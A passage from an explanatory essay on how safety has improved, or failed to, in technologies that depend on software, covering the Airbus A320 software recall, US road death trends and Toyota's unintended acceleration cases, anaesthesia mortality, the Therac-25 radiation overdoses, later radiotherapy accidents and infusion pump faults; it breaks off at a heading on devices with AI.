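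The response was fast. On the day of Airbus's announcement, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before each affected aircraft's next passenger flight. About 6,000 aircraft might have been affected, roughly half of the A320 family in service. The work took about three hours per aircraft, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets were expected to need new hardware, which would take longer. But by 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix, according to Airbus (2025).

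Airbus and the regulators acted before investigators had reached firm conclusions about the cause, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. The possible consequences were serious enough to act on, since EASA feared that the elevator could move so violently that it would break the aircraft. By contrast, airlines kept flying the MAX after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people.

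Everyone may have been more cautious after the MAX, but Airbus also had an easier decision than Boeing. Airlines could go back to L103+, which was already proven in service, and lose only a few hours. Boeing had no earlier MAX software to restore, because every MAX had flown with MCAS. Grounding the MAX would have kept it out of service until engineers had written and tested new software. Investigators of the JetBlue incident could also examine an intact aircraft, working recorders and the computers themselves.

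Testing would probably never have found a fault this rare. An airliner flies roughly 3,000 hours a year, so a fleet of 6,000 flies about 18 million. A fault that appears once in ten million hours would appear in that fleet within about seven months, while a test laboratory with ten machines would need more than a century to find it.

The cause is still not settled. In January 2026, the safety board described ELAC software design only as a "possible contributing factor" and was still investigating. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) used similar wording, kept the ban on L104 and allowed airlines to fit approved later versions. Airlines that went back to L103+ removed the suspected hazard but gave up L104's extra protection against loss of control.

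## Cars

Cars test whether the growing-pains argument holds for a dangerous machine that ordinary people operate. Motor vehicles have killed more than four million Americans since 1899, according to Wittasek's *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (2026). About 240 million people in the United States hold a driving licence, and fatal crashes are so frequent that officials study them mainly as statistics. Airlines, by contrast, employ trained crews, and investigators examine their serious crashes one by one.

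### Deaths per mile

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has estimated deaths and mileage for every year since 1900. Except for 2025, the figures below come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The 2025 figures come from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates the safety of American cars.

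| Year | Vehicle miles (billions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 206 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1940 | 302 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1950 | 458 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1960 | 719 | 36,399 | 5.06 |
| 1966 | 926 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1980 | 1,527 | 51,091 | 3.35 |
| 1990 | 2,144 | 44,599 | 2.08 |
| 2000 | 2,747 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
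| 2014 | 3,026 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 3,132 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 3,324 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1921 and 1972, the death rate per mile driven fell by more than four fifths, but Americans drove 23 times as far, so yearly deaths quadrupled. After 1972, the rate fell by a factor of four while driving grew by a factor of 2.6, so yearly deaths dropped by about a third.

The rate rose at first, from 36 in 1900 to 45 in 1909, although the mileage figures for those years can only be rough. From 1921 to 2010 it halved about every 20 years, whereas Barnett found that the risk of flying halved every 10 years.

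Deaths have fallen less per person than per mile, because people drive more than they used to. *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, puts the fall since 1975 at 64% per mile and 44% per person.

### Where progress stalled

The rate reached its lowest full-year level, 1.08, in 2014. NHTSA estimates that it was 1.10 in 2025, so eleven years of newer cars brought no lasting improvement.

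In between, the death rate rose sharply. Americans drove 11% less in 2020 than in 2019, yet 7% more of them died on the roads, and in 2021 the rate was the highest since 2006. The cars had hardly changed in that time, but more drivers sped on the emptier roads, and more of those who died had not worn seat belts. Deaths have since fallen for 15 quarters in a row. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports NHTSA's estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. That may point to a record low, but the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

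Pedestrians have done worse than people in cars. Drivers killed 4,109 pedestrians in 2009 and, according to Wittasek, 7,080 in 2024. That increase accounts for more than half of the rise in all road deaths between those years. Researchers disagree about how much taller vehicles, faster roads and distracted drivers contributed to the increase in pedestrian deaths.

Other rich countries have made much more progress than the United States. Britain had 7,985 road deaths in 1966 and 1,624 in 2023, a fall of 80%, while American deaths fell by only 20%. Driving at least tripled in both countries, so growth in traffic doesn't explain the gap. Britain now has about 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. As with boilers, the same technology has had very different results under different rules, and the United States could have adopted more of Britain's rules.

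People can also get used to a technology that still causes many deaths. Wittasek recounts a thought experiment that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi put to first-year law students. In it, a malevolent god offers to make life more pleasant in exchange for a thousand young lives a year, chosen at random. Nearly all the students refused the offer. Calabresi then asked them how it differed from the car, which was killing far more people.

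### What made driving safer

For decades carmakers blamed road deaths on drivers. Most crashes do involve a driver's mistake, but the car's design can affect whether the driver survives. In an old car, a rigid steering column could crush the chest of a driver who might have survived hitting something softer.

Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made this case to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). He argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in a crash but chose to spend the money on styling. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect in January 1968.

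Nader's best-known example, the Chevrolet Corvair, was weaker than his general argument. In 1972 NHTSA concluded that the early Corvair was no more likely to go out of control than comparable cars.

The act's effect is hard to see in the death rate alone. The rate fell by about 3.3% a year before the act (1921 to 1966) and by about 3.6% a year after it (1966 to 2010).

Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, tried to separate the effect of better vehicles from everything else. NHTSA, where he worked, had published 82 evaluations of safety features since 1975. These typically compared crashes of cars built just before a model got a feature with crashes of those built just after.

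Kahane illustrates his method with 1,000 drivers who die in head-on collisions in cars with 1960 technology:

- Steering columns that absorb energy cut such deaths by 12.1%, leaving 879.
- Lap-and-shoulder belts cut the remaining deaths by 42%, leaving 510.
- Airbags cut those by 25.3%, leaving 381.

He then worked backwards from actual deaths. For every 381 belted drivers who died this way in cars with all these features, he inferred that the features had saved another 619. Across all types of crash and feature, he estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of the estimated 27,621 lives saved in 2012.

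Kahane also compared the fall in risk from better vehicles with the fall from all other causes, such as better roads, less drunk driving and faster ambulances. He set each at 100 in 1960. Multiplying the two and dividing by 100 gives the death rate per mile for people in cars and light trucks:

| Year | Vehicles | Everything else | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1983 | 87 | 51 | 44 |
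| 2012 | 44 | 43 | 19 |

Vehicle improvements and other changes contributed about equally over the whole period, but at different times. Until 1983, most of the improvement had little to do with cars. The many baby boomers who started driving in the 1960s had helped push the death rate up, and by 1975 they were reaching an age at which people crash less. New interstate highways and a national 55 mph speed limit also helped. After 1983, most of the improvement came from better vehicles and more people wearing seat belts.

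The total includes lives saved by features that manufacturers fitted before any standard required them, and by some they would have fitted anyway, so it is not an estimate of what the 1966 act achieved. Only 2,935 of those saved were pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, which may help explain why pedestrian deaths could rise while cars became safer for their occupants.

Jensen, writing for the news site FairWarning, reports a far higher estimate by Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, that federal and state policies prevented 5.8 million deaths from 1968 to 2015. This is hard to believe. If the death rate had stayed at its 1967 level, about 3.5 million more people would have died than did. Robertson's estimate can therefore be right only if the rate would have risen without those policies, after falling for most of the previous half-century.

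### Seat belts that nobody wore

American carmakers first offered factory-fitted lap belts in 1956. Few buyers wanted them, and in 1960 they saved only about 115 lives, by Kahane's estimate. The government required belts in new cars from 1968, but most people left them unfastened. In 1984, states began to fine people who didn't wear them. The annual number of lives saved by vehicle technology rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, mostly because people started using belts that had been in their cars for years.

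We can estimate how many people died because of the delay. In 1984 vehicle technology saved about 14% of the occupants who would otherwise have died, and by 1988 it was saving about 25%. At the 1988 percentage, nearly 3,900 more people would have survived in 1984 alone. Existing technology would have saved most of them if people had accepted a small inconvenience and legislators had been willing to impose it.

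Similar delays still occur. According to Potter, NHTSA recently gave automakers two more years to fit automatic emergency braking to all new cars and light trucks, although its analysts expect the rule to prevent 362 deaths a year once it is fully in force.

### Do safer cars invite riskier driving?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1975 that the new standards had not reduced deaths. He reasoned that drivers have less incentive to be careful when a crash is less likely to kill them. Winston and Maheshri (2016) trace the idea to an earlier paper by Lave and Weber and give other examples, such as people who leave childproof caps off their medicine bottles.

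According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the standards covered seat belts, steering columns, windscreens, brakes and padded instrument panels. Peltzman used earlier trends to estimate how many people would have died without the standards, then compared that number with actual deaths. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that his research assistant could not find any benefit. He concluded that drivers had taken more risks, and that extra deaths among people outside the car had cancelled out the lives saved inside it. He put this fairly cautiously in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

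His objection reveals a gap in Kahane's method. Kahane started with people who had died in crashes and worked out how many others must have survived similar ones. If belts made drivers more reckless, some of those crashes would not have happened without belts, and Kahane would have counted their survivors as lives saved. The extra crashes would appear only under "everything else".

But Peltzman was looking for a small effect. His data ended in 1972, when many cars on the road were older than the standards. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology saved 2,226 people that year, equal to 4% of road deaths. A forecast of what would have happened without the standards could easily be wrong by that much, especially with so many baby boomers learning to drive. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* argues that Peltzman left out data showing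 that the standards worked.

Later researchers mostly found that any riskier driving was too slight to cancel the benefit. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA assumed, but it found no significant evidence that drivers became less careful.

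Seat-belt laws are a good test because states passed them at different times. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) used data from 1983 to 2019 and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. If Peltzman were right, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but most of the paper's calculations showed no increase. Calculations that gave more weight to populous states, however, usually showed an increase where a state had tightened a weaker law, so Peltzman's effect may exist on a small scale.

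This offsetting effect may be much stronger among people with more to gain from speed, such as racing drivers, who may win a race by taking a corner faster when a commuter would save only a second or two. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safer cars left the number of driver casualties in Formula One unchanged from 1963 to 1973.

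### Toyota's unintended acceleration

Some of the newer safety features are software. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid, and Kahane estimates that it saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of cars had it. By then software also controlled the throttle in most new cars. Sensors in the accelerator pedal send a signal to a computer, which controls how far a motor opens the throttle.

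In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and killed an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family. A floor mat that didn't fit the car had trapped the accelerator. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals. Many owners who had reported sudden acceleration suspected the electronics instead, and NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate.

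NHTSA and NASA published their findings in February 2011. After examining the software and testing the electronics, the engineers had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. NHTSA knew of two mechanical causes, the mats and the sticking pedals, and thought that many of the other drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. The crash recorders it examined from 58 cars supported this, showing that more than half of the drivers had not braked at all.

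The US transportation secretary announced that there was no electronic cause. NASA's engineers had been more careful. They pointed out that nobody could prove such a complex system would never cause an acceleration, and that their failure to find an electronic cause did not rule one out.

A counterexample emerged at a trial in Oklahoma in October 2013. In 2007, Jean Bookout was driving a 2005 Camry when it sped up as she left a highway. She was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The car left long skid marks, which suggested that Bookout was braking.

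Michael Barr, a software engineer testifying for Bookout and Schwarz's family, had studied Toyota's code for many months under strict secrecy. He described how the throttle could stick open:

1. The engine computer ran many tasks at once, and one of them both set the throttle and handled several of the safety checks.
2. A single flipped bit in memory could stop that task while the others kept running, and the throttle could then stay open.
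3. A separate monitor, which should have noticed that a task had died, could miss it.
4. One remaining safety check might not work for a driver who was already braking until she took her foot right off the pedal, which few people would do in a runaway car.

Barr and his colleagues had deliberately stopped the task in test cars and lost control of the throttle. He also testified that the 2005 Camry's main memory could not correct flipped bits, although NASA had believed it could. Philip Koopman, a specialist in safety-critical software at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the program for having thousands of variables that almost any part of it could change, which makes it very hard to predict the effects of a single error.

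The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million. Before it could consider punitive damages, Toyota settled for an undisclosed sum.

Barr had shown that the software could fail dangerously, but not that it had done so in Bookout's car. A flipped bit disappears when the computer restarts, so it would have left no trace. The jury had to decide only what was more likely than not, and because the case settled, no higher court reviewed the evidence. Few outsiders could check Barr's work, because Toyota's code was a trade secret. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal investigation into misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals, not software.

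Wrong pedals and floor mats probably explain most of the reports, but a rare software failure could explain a few. MacKenzie's suspicion that software errors are under-reported applies well here. Even if software caused every death that owners blamed on it, the deaths would be too few to show in the national rate.

Toyota could reduce the danger without settling the question. After the recalls, it began fitting software that cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals. This helps if a mat has trapped the accelerator. It could also help after some electronic failures, if the task that cuts the power is still running, but it doesn't help a driver who has pressed the wrong pedal.

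### Software recalls

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal standards, whereas regulators must approve an airliner before it carries passengers. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, an opinion piece by a campaigner for road safety, blames self-certification for recalls that affect tens of millions of cars a year. Most of the systems in those cars are mechanical or electrical, but a single software fault can now account for a million cars or more:

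| Year | Maker | Vehicles recalled | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Toyota | 1.9 million | Hybrids could lose power |
| 2016 | General Motors | 4.3 million | Airbags and belt tensioners might not work in a crash |
| 2023 | Tesla | 2 million | Too little to keep drivers attentive while the car steered itself |
| 2025 | Ford | 1.1 million | Rear-view camera image could freeze or disappear |

The General Motors fault was linked to at least one death. A test program for the airbag computer could start running during ordinary driving and disable the airbags. Drivers would have had no reason to suspect a problem before a crash.

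Software recalls could rise even if cars were not becoming more dangerous. Tesla sent its correction to two million cars over the internet, without bringing them into a workshop, and a maker that can do this has less reason to resist a recall. American regulators also count a correction as a recall even if it only requires a download. To tell whether software is getting safer, we would need to know how many crashes it causes per mile, but police reports rarely record whether software caused a crash.

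A recall doesn't always fix the problem. In 2018 Toyota recalled 2.4 million hybrids, including cars it had already repaired in recalls in 2014 and 2015, because the software from those repairs didn't cover another way the cars could lose power.

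## Anaesthesia, radiotherapy and medical devices

Medical accidents are harder to count than airliner crashes and easier to overlook, because when a patient dies in hospital, doctors may disagree about whether the treatment or the disease was the cause. Even so, anaesthesia has a reputation as the branch of medicine that learned from its mistakes the way aviation did.

### How much safer anaesthesia became

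Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) reviewed the records of 599,548 patients at ten university hospitals from 1948 to 1952. Of these patients, 7,977 died, most of them from the disease that had brought them to hospital. Beecher and Todd blamed anaesthesia for one death in every 1,560 patients, or about 6.4 per 10,000. They pointed out that in 1952 anaesthesia had killed 2.4 times as many people as polio.

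Up to the mid-1980s the death rate may still have been 1 or 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics, according to *From the Literature* from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which the American profession set up in 1985. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, put the rate at one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anaesthetics, down from 2 per 10,000 in the 1980s. That would make anaesthesia 40 to 60 times safer in less than twenty years. A similar gain in air travel took about half a century.

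Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed published death rates from 1966 to 2000 and concluded that mortality had been fairly stable in recent decades. Only one study had found a rate as low as one in 200,000. It counted only deaths that occurred during the operation, in fairly healthy patients, with anaesthesia as the sole cause. Most earlier researchers had counted deaths more broadly.

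Lagasse's own records, from two hospital networks that gave 184,472 anaesthetics in the 1990s, show how much the definition matters:

| What counts as a death | Deaths | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any death within two days of the procedure | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| An error by anaesthesia staff contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,200 |
| The error was a major cause | 4 | 1 in 46,100 |
| The error was a major cause, the patient was fairly healthy and legal action followed | 1 | 1 in 126,700 fairly healthy patients |

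Using the second definition for the 1980s and the last one for the 1990s would show a nearly tenfold improvement even if nothing had changed. Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Australia's rate rose from one death in 79,509 in 1997–1999 to one in 56,000 in 2000–2002, but Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management's *Safety in Anaesthesia* argues that anaesthesia had not become more dangerous.

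The anaesthetic death rate probably did fall, though by less than the Institute of Medicine claimed. Most studies since about 2000 have found fewer than 1 death per 10,000, a two- to threefold improvement on the 1980s, according to *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*. French researchers estimated from a national survey that the rate in 1999 was about a tenth of the rate around 1980. Hospitals also operate on older and sicker patients than they used to, so care can have improved even where the death rate stayed flat.

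The improvement is clearer over the longer period. The death rate Beecher and Todd found was about eight times the one Lagasse found when he counted every death that an error had contributed to. If the two rates are roughly comparable, the risk halved about every 15 years, faster than on American roads and slower than in aviation.

Anaesthesia is still much more dangerous than flying, hour for hour. APSF's *Anesthesia Safety* assumes that one anaesthetic in 100,000 causes a preventable death, that one airline passenger in ten million dies, and that the anaesthetic and the flight each last two hours. On those assumptions, an hour under anaesthetic carries 100 times the risk of an hour in an airliner.

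### Why anaesthetists changed their methods

Anaesthetists borrowed one of their main methods from aviation. In *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies*, Pierce describes a 1978 paper by the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues as a landmark. Cooper's team asked anaesthetists to describe incidents that had harmed a patient or could have, such as a breathing tube coming loose. Human error accounted for about four fifths of these incidents. Most of the patients were not harmed, so hospitals could learn from mistakes without waiting for a death, much as airlines learned from the near misses that pilots reported to NASA.

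They also had a financial reason to change and to find the causes of accidents, as did the people who paid for boiler accidents in Britain. American anaesthetists were among the most expensive doctors to insure, with premiums averaging more than $30,000 a year, according to Joshi (2005). In 1985 their professional society began analysing closed malpractice claims to find out how patients had been injured. Harvard's teaching hospitals had by then adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients, and the society issued its own in 1986. Premiums later fell by more than $10,000.

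Gaba (2000) adds in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* that anaesthesia can be dangerous but doesn't cure anyone. A surgeon whose patient dies may have been attempting the only available cure, but an anaesthetist's patient needs only to sleep through the operation and wake up. Gaba thinks this attracts cautious people to the work.

The best-known new device was the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Before hospitals had it, an anaesthetist might notice a lack of oxygen only when the patient's skin turned blue. In a trial published in 1993, Danish researchers randomly assigned nearly 21,000 patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter. Staff with oximeters detected low oxygen 19 times as often, but the researchers found no significant difference in deaths.

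The trial was probably too small to detect a fall in anaesthetic deaths even if oximeters prevented half of them, so its result does not show that oximeters are useless. At 1 or 2 such deaths per 10,000, each group would have had only one or two. The case for oximeters therefore depends more on reasoning about how patients die than on measured lives saved. Oximeters also came into use along with better drugs, better training and other monitors, and nobody has separated their effects.

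### The Therac-25

AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government, was removing safeguards from its radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, while anaesthetists were adding monitors. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation. AECL had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account.

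The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a much more intense electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the target into the beam's path for X-ray treatment and replaced it with magnets that spread the weaker beam for electron treatment. The main danger was that the intense beam would come on with no target in the way.

Mechanical interlocks and independent circuits prevented this on an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had a computer mainly for convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL left out many of these safeguards and relied on software instead. Its programmers reused code from the Therac-20 and the still older Therac-6.

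In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason for the figure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, did not require full approval. AECL only had to show that the machine was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

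A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, an old unit of radiation dose. The six patients received far more:

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 in one or two doses | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Survived with scars and a minor disability |
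| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April; already had terminal cancer |

#### Denials and a wrong repair

The Marietta patient told the technician that he had burned her, and he said that was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire without spreading its beam, the company's engineers said it could not. The patient sued in autumn 1985, but AECL did not investigate.

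In Hamilton, the machine kept stopping and showing that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed a key to continue each time, because the machine often stopped for harmless reasons. AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected a fault in the switch that detected the turntable's position, redesigned that part and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Yet it told the FDA it could not be sure of the cause. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software fault that AECL had left in place.

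AECL's claim made the next accident harder to recognise. When the first Yakima patient developed a striped burn, the staff did not suspect an overdose, because AECL had just told them how much safer the machine was. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Seven months after the accident in Hamilton, AECL wrote to the Yakima hospital that no malfunction of the Therac-25 could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

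In September 1985 an independent consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had recommended a better repair, a separate device to check the turntable's position. Canadian regulators asked for one in November, but AECL didn't add it until after the sixth overdose.

#### Two software faults

The operator at Tyler had done her job for some time and typed quickly. On 21 March 1986 she entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, moved the cursor up to correct it and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds. The software then went wrong in four steps:

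1. Her first entry made the software start setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. The software checked for corrections only near the start of that time, so it missed hers.
3. Another part of the program, running at the same time, picked up the correction and moved the turntable to its position for electrons.
4. The screen showed the corrected treatment as ready, but the machine was set to fire the intense beam with no target in place.

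Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two tasks acts first. It was an easy mistake to make in this program because, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*, several tasks could read and change the same data with no real synchronisation between them.

Staff at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a serious accident. Only fast typing triggered the fault, so it became more dangerous as operators gained experience. Reliability growth models, however, assume that people keep using a program in the same way.

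The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. It also showed a small underdose, because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The operator pressed the key to continue. She couldn't see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He was trying to get off the table when the beam hit him again.

Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. One reportedly said an overdose was impossible, and they suggested the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April. Four days later the same operator corrected the same mistake in the same way, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

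This time Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service himself. He and the operator repeated what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. When an AECL engineer called to say he couldn't reproduce it, Hager told him that he needed to enter the data faster.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students began practising on one, because the students corrected their entries in unusual ways. The independent circuits had kept the beam off every time. The Therac-20 had therefore injured nobody, but AECL could infer from its record only that the software was safe when other safeguards could stop the beam.

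As a temporary fix, AECL had hospitals remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the switch. The FDA complained that the company's letter described neither the defect nor the danger. AECL then spent months revising a plan for permanent repairs and had not yet installed them when the machine overdosed the second Yakima patient on 17 January 1987.

A different fault caused that accident. While staff set up a treatment, the software repeatedly ran a routine that checked whether everything was in place. It used a number to record whether it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning it did not. The program added 1 to this number on every pass, rather than setting it to a fixed value such as 1. The number was stored in a single byte, which can hold at most 255, so it went back to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the software skipped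 the check. The turntable was still in the position staff used to line up the patient with a light, and the beam came on with no target in its path.

An AECL manager acknowledged that the repairs planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this overdose, but they came too late, as the fix did for the Patriot battery at Dhahran.

#### How the repairs finally happened

In February 1987 the FDA and Canadian regulators had AECL recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25. An FDA director wrote in an internal memo that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous glitches. The agency demanded protection that didn't depend on finding every glitch. The final plan had more than 20 changes, including a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software did.

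Leveson and Turner give much of the credit to the hospitals' physicists, who found the problems, formed a group to exchange information and pressed AECL for changes. The main lesson Leveson and Turner draw is that fixing one bug at a time would never have made the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug".

Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents. The Comet crashes, by contrast, had a court of inquiry. American hospitals did not have to report such accidents until Congress changed the law in 1990, so each hospital could believe that its burned patient was the only one. In 1989, a congressional watchdog told Congress that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

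### Radiotherapy after the Therac-25

Most later accidents began with treatment-planning software. At Panama's National Oncology Institute, doctors shielded healthy tissue with metal blocks, and the software calculated how long to leave the beam on. It accepted no more than four blocks. In 2000 doctors wanted to use a fifth, and staff found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one. But if they traced the outline in certain ways, the software calculated about twice the correct treatment time and gave no warning.

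By early 2001, 28 patients had received overdoses. Eight had died by May, and investigators from the International Atomic Energy Agency judged that radiation had probably killed at least five. Panamanian prosecutors charged the physicists who had used the program.

In 2004, a hospital in Épinal, eastern France, switched from shaping the radiation beam with a metal wedge to producing the same effect by moving part of the machine during treatment. Some staff kept choosing the settings for metal wedges, in a program whose screens were in English. About two dozen men with prostate cancer received at least 20% too much radiation in 2004 and 2005, and several died. The hospital's independent dose check did not work with the new method, so staff had stopped using it.

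In 2010 *The New York Times* published a series on similar accidents in the United States. Scott Jerome-Parks, one of the victims, had radiotherapy for tongue cancer at a Manhattan hospital in 2005. A computer crashed while a physicist was saving his treatment plan, and it lost the instructions for the metal leaves that should have narrowed the beam. In three sessions, the machine treated him with the leaves wide open, at about seven times the intended dose. A screen showed that the leaves were open, but nobody noticed. He died in 2007.

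One lesson from the Therac-25 does seem to have carried over, since none of these machines fired an intense beam with nothing in its path. The overdoses were also smaller. Patients in Panama received about twice their prescribed dose, while the first Tyler patient received about 100 times his.

Other mistakes were familiar. The planning program in Panama accepted a dangerous entry without a warning, as the Therac-25 had. An independent check before the first treatment could have revealed the errors at Épinal and in Manhattan, and even a rough hand calculation would have revealed the one in Panama.

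Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, found little progress thirty years after the accidents. Engineers were still replacing hardware safeguards with software, and they still assumed that code which had been safe in one machine would be safe in another. In some later radiotherapy accidents, operators could not see or respond to error messages and were then blamed. She thought that the FDA had responded impressively once it understood the Therac-25 accidents, but that its later regulation of medical software was weak.

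She also argues that nearly all software accidents come from flawed requirements, as in the 737 MAX crashes, so the coding errors in the Therac-25 were unusual. Panama fits her argument, because the main problem there was that nobody had specified what the program should do with an outline it couldn't interpret.

Her best example of success comes from outside medicine. Before 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. After losing the *Thresher* that year, it created a strict safety programme that bases decisions on verifiable evidence and forbids estimates of how likely an accident is. Over the next 54 years, the Navy lost no submarine certified under the programme. Like the Comet, the *Thresher* supports the growing-pains argument, but only because the Navy changed how it worked.

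#### Is there an error rate?

Leveson gives examples rather than rates, and radiotherapy has no long-run data on serious errors per treatment comparable to Barnett's data on deaths per flight. Counts of errors do exist, such as the 621 mistakes *The New York Times* found in New York State's records for 2001 to 2008. But hospitals differ in what they report, and there is no matching figure for the number of treatments given.

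The Therac-25 in Tyler treated about 250 patients a year. If all eleven machines did the same for an average of two and a half years, they treated about 7,000 patients and severely overdosed six, or roughly one in 1,100. At that rate, a country that treats half a million patients a year would have more than 450 such overdoses annually. Hundreds of burns that severe would be hard to miss even with poor reporting, so this kind of accident has almost certainly become much rarer per patient.

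The same reasoning doesn't work for smaller errors. A patient who receives 10% too much radiation may have no unusual symptoms for months, and one who receives too little may simply die of cancer. This helps explain why the British hospital that underdosed its patients took nine years to notice.

### Infusion pumps

Software faults can persist even in a familiar product. By 2010, hospitals had relied for decades on electronic infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. In April of that year, the FDA announced that from 2005 to 2009 it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events, including deaths, involving these pumps. Manufacturers conducted 87 recalls over the same period.

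Software defects were among the most common problems. Some pumps registered one key press twice, so a nurse who entered 5 might get 55. Others sounded alarms for no reason or failed to sound them when needed. A month later the FDA ordered one manufacturer, Baxter, to recall all of its Colleague pumps, about 200,000 of them, after years of failed attempts to correct their faults.

These figures show that decades of use had not eliminated serious software faults. They don't give an accident rate, though, and many of the reports concern malfunctions that hurt nobody.

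One reason is that manufacturers kept changing the product. Newer pumps have software that warns nurses about implausible doses, which can prevent deadly mistakes, but the added code can also introduce errors. Airbus faced the same trade-off with the L104 update. Pump software problems have continued since 2010. In 2020, BD recalled about 774,000 Alaris pumps, largely because of software errors, after reports of 55 injuries and one death.

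### Devices with AI

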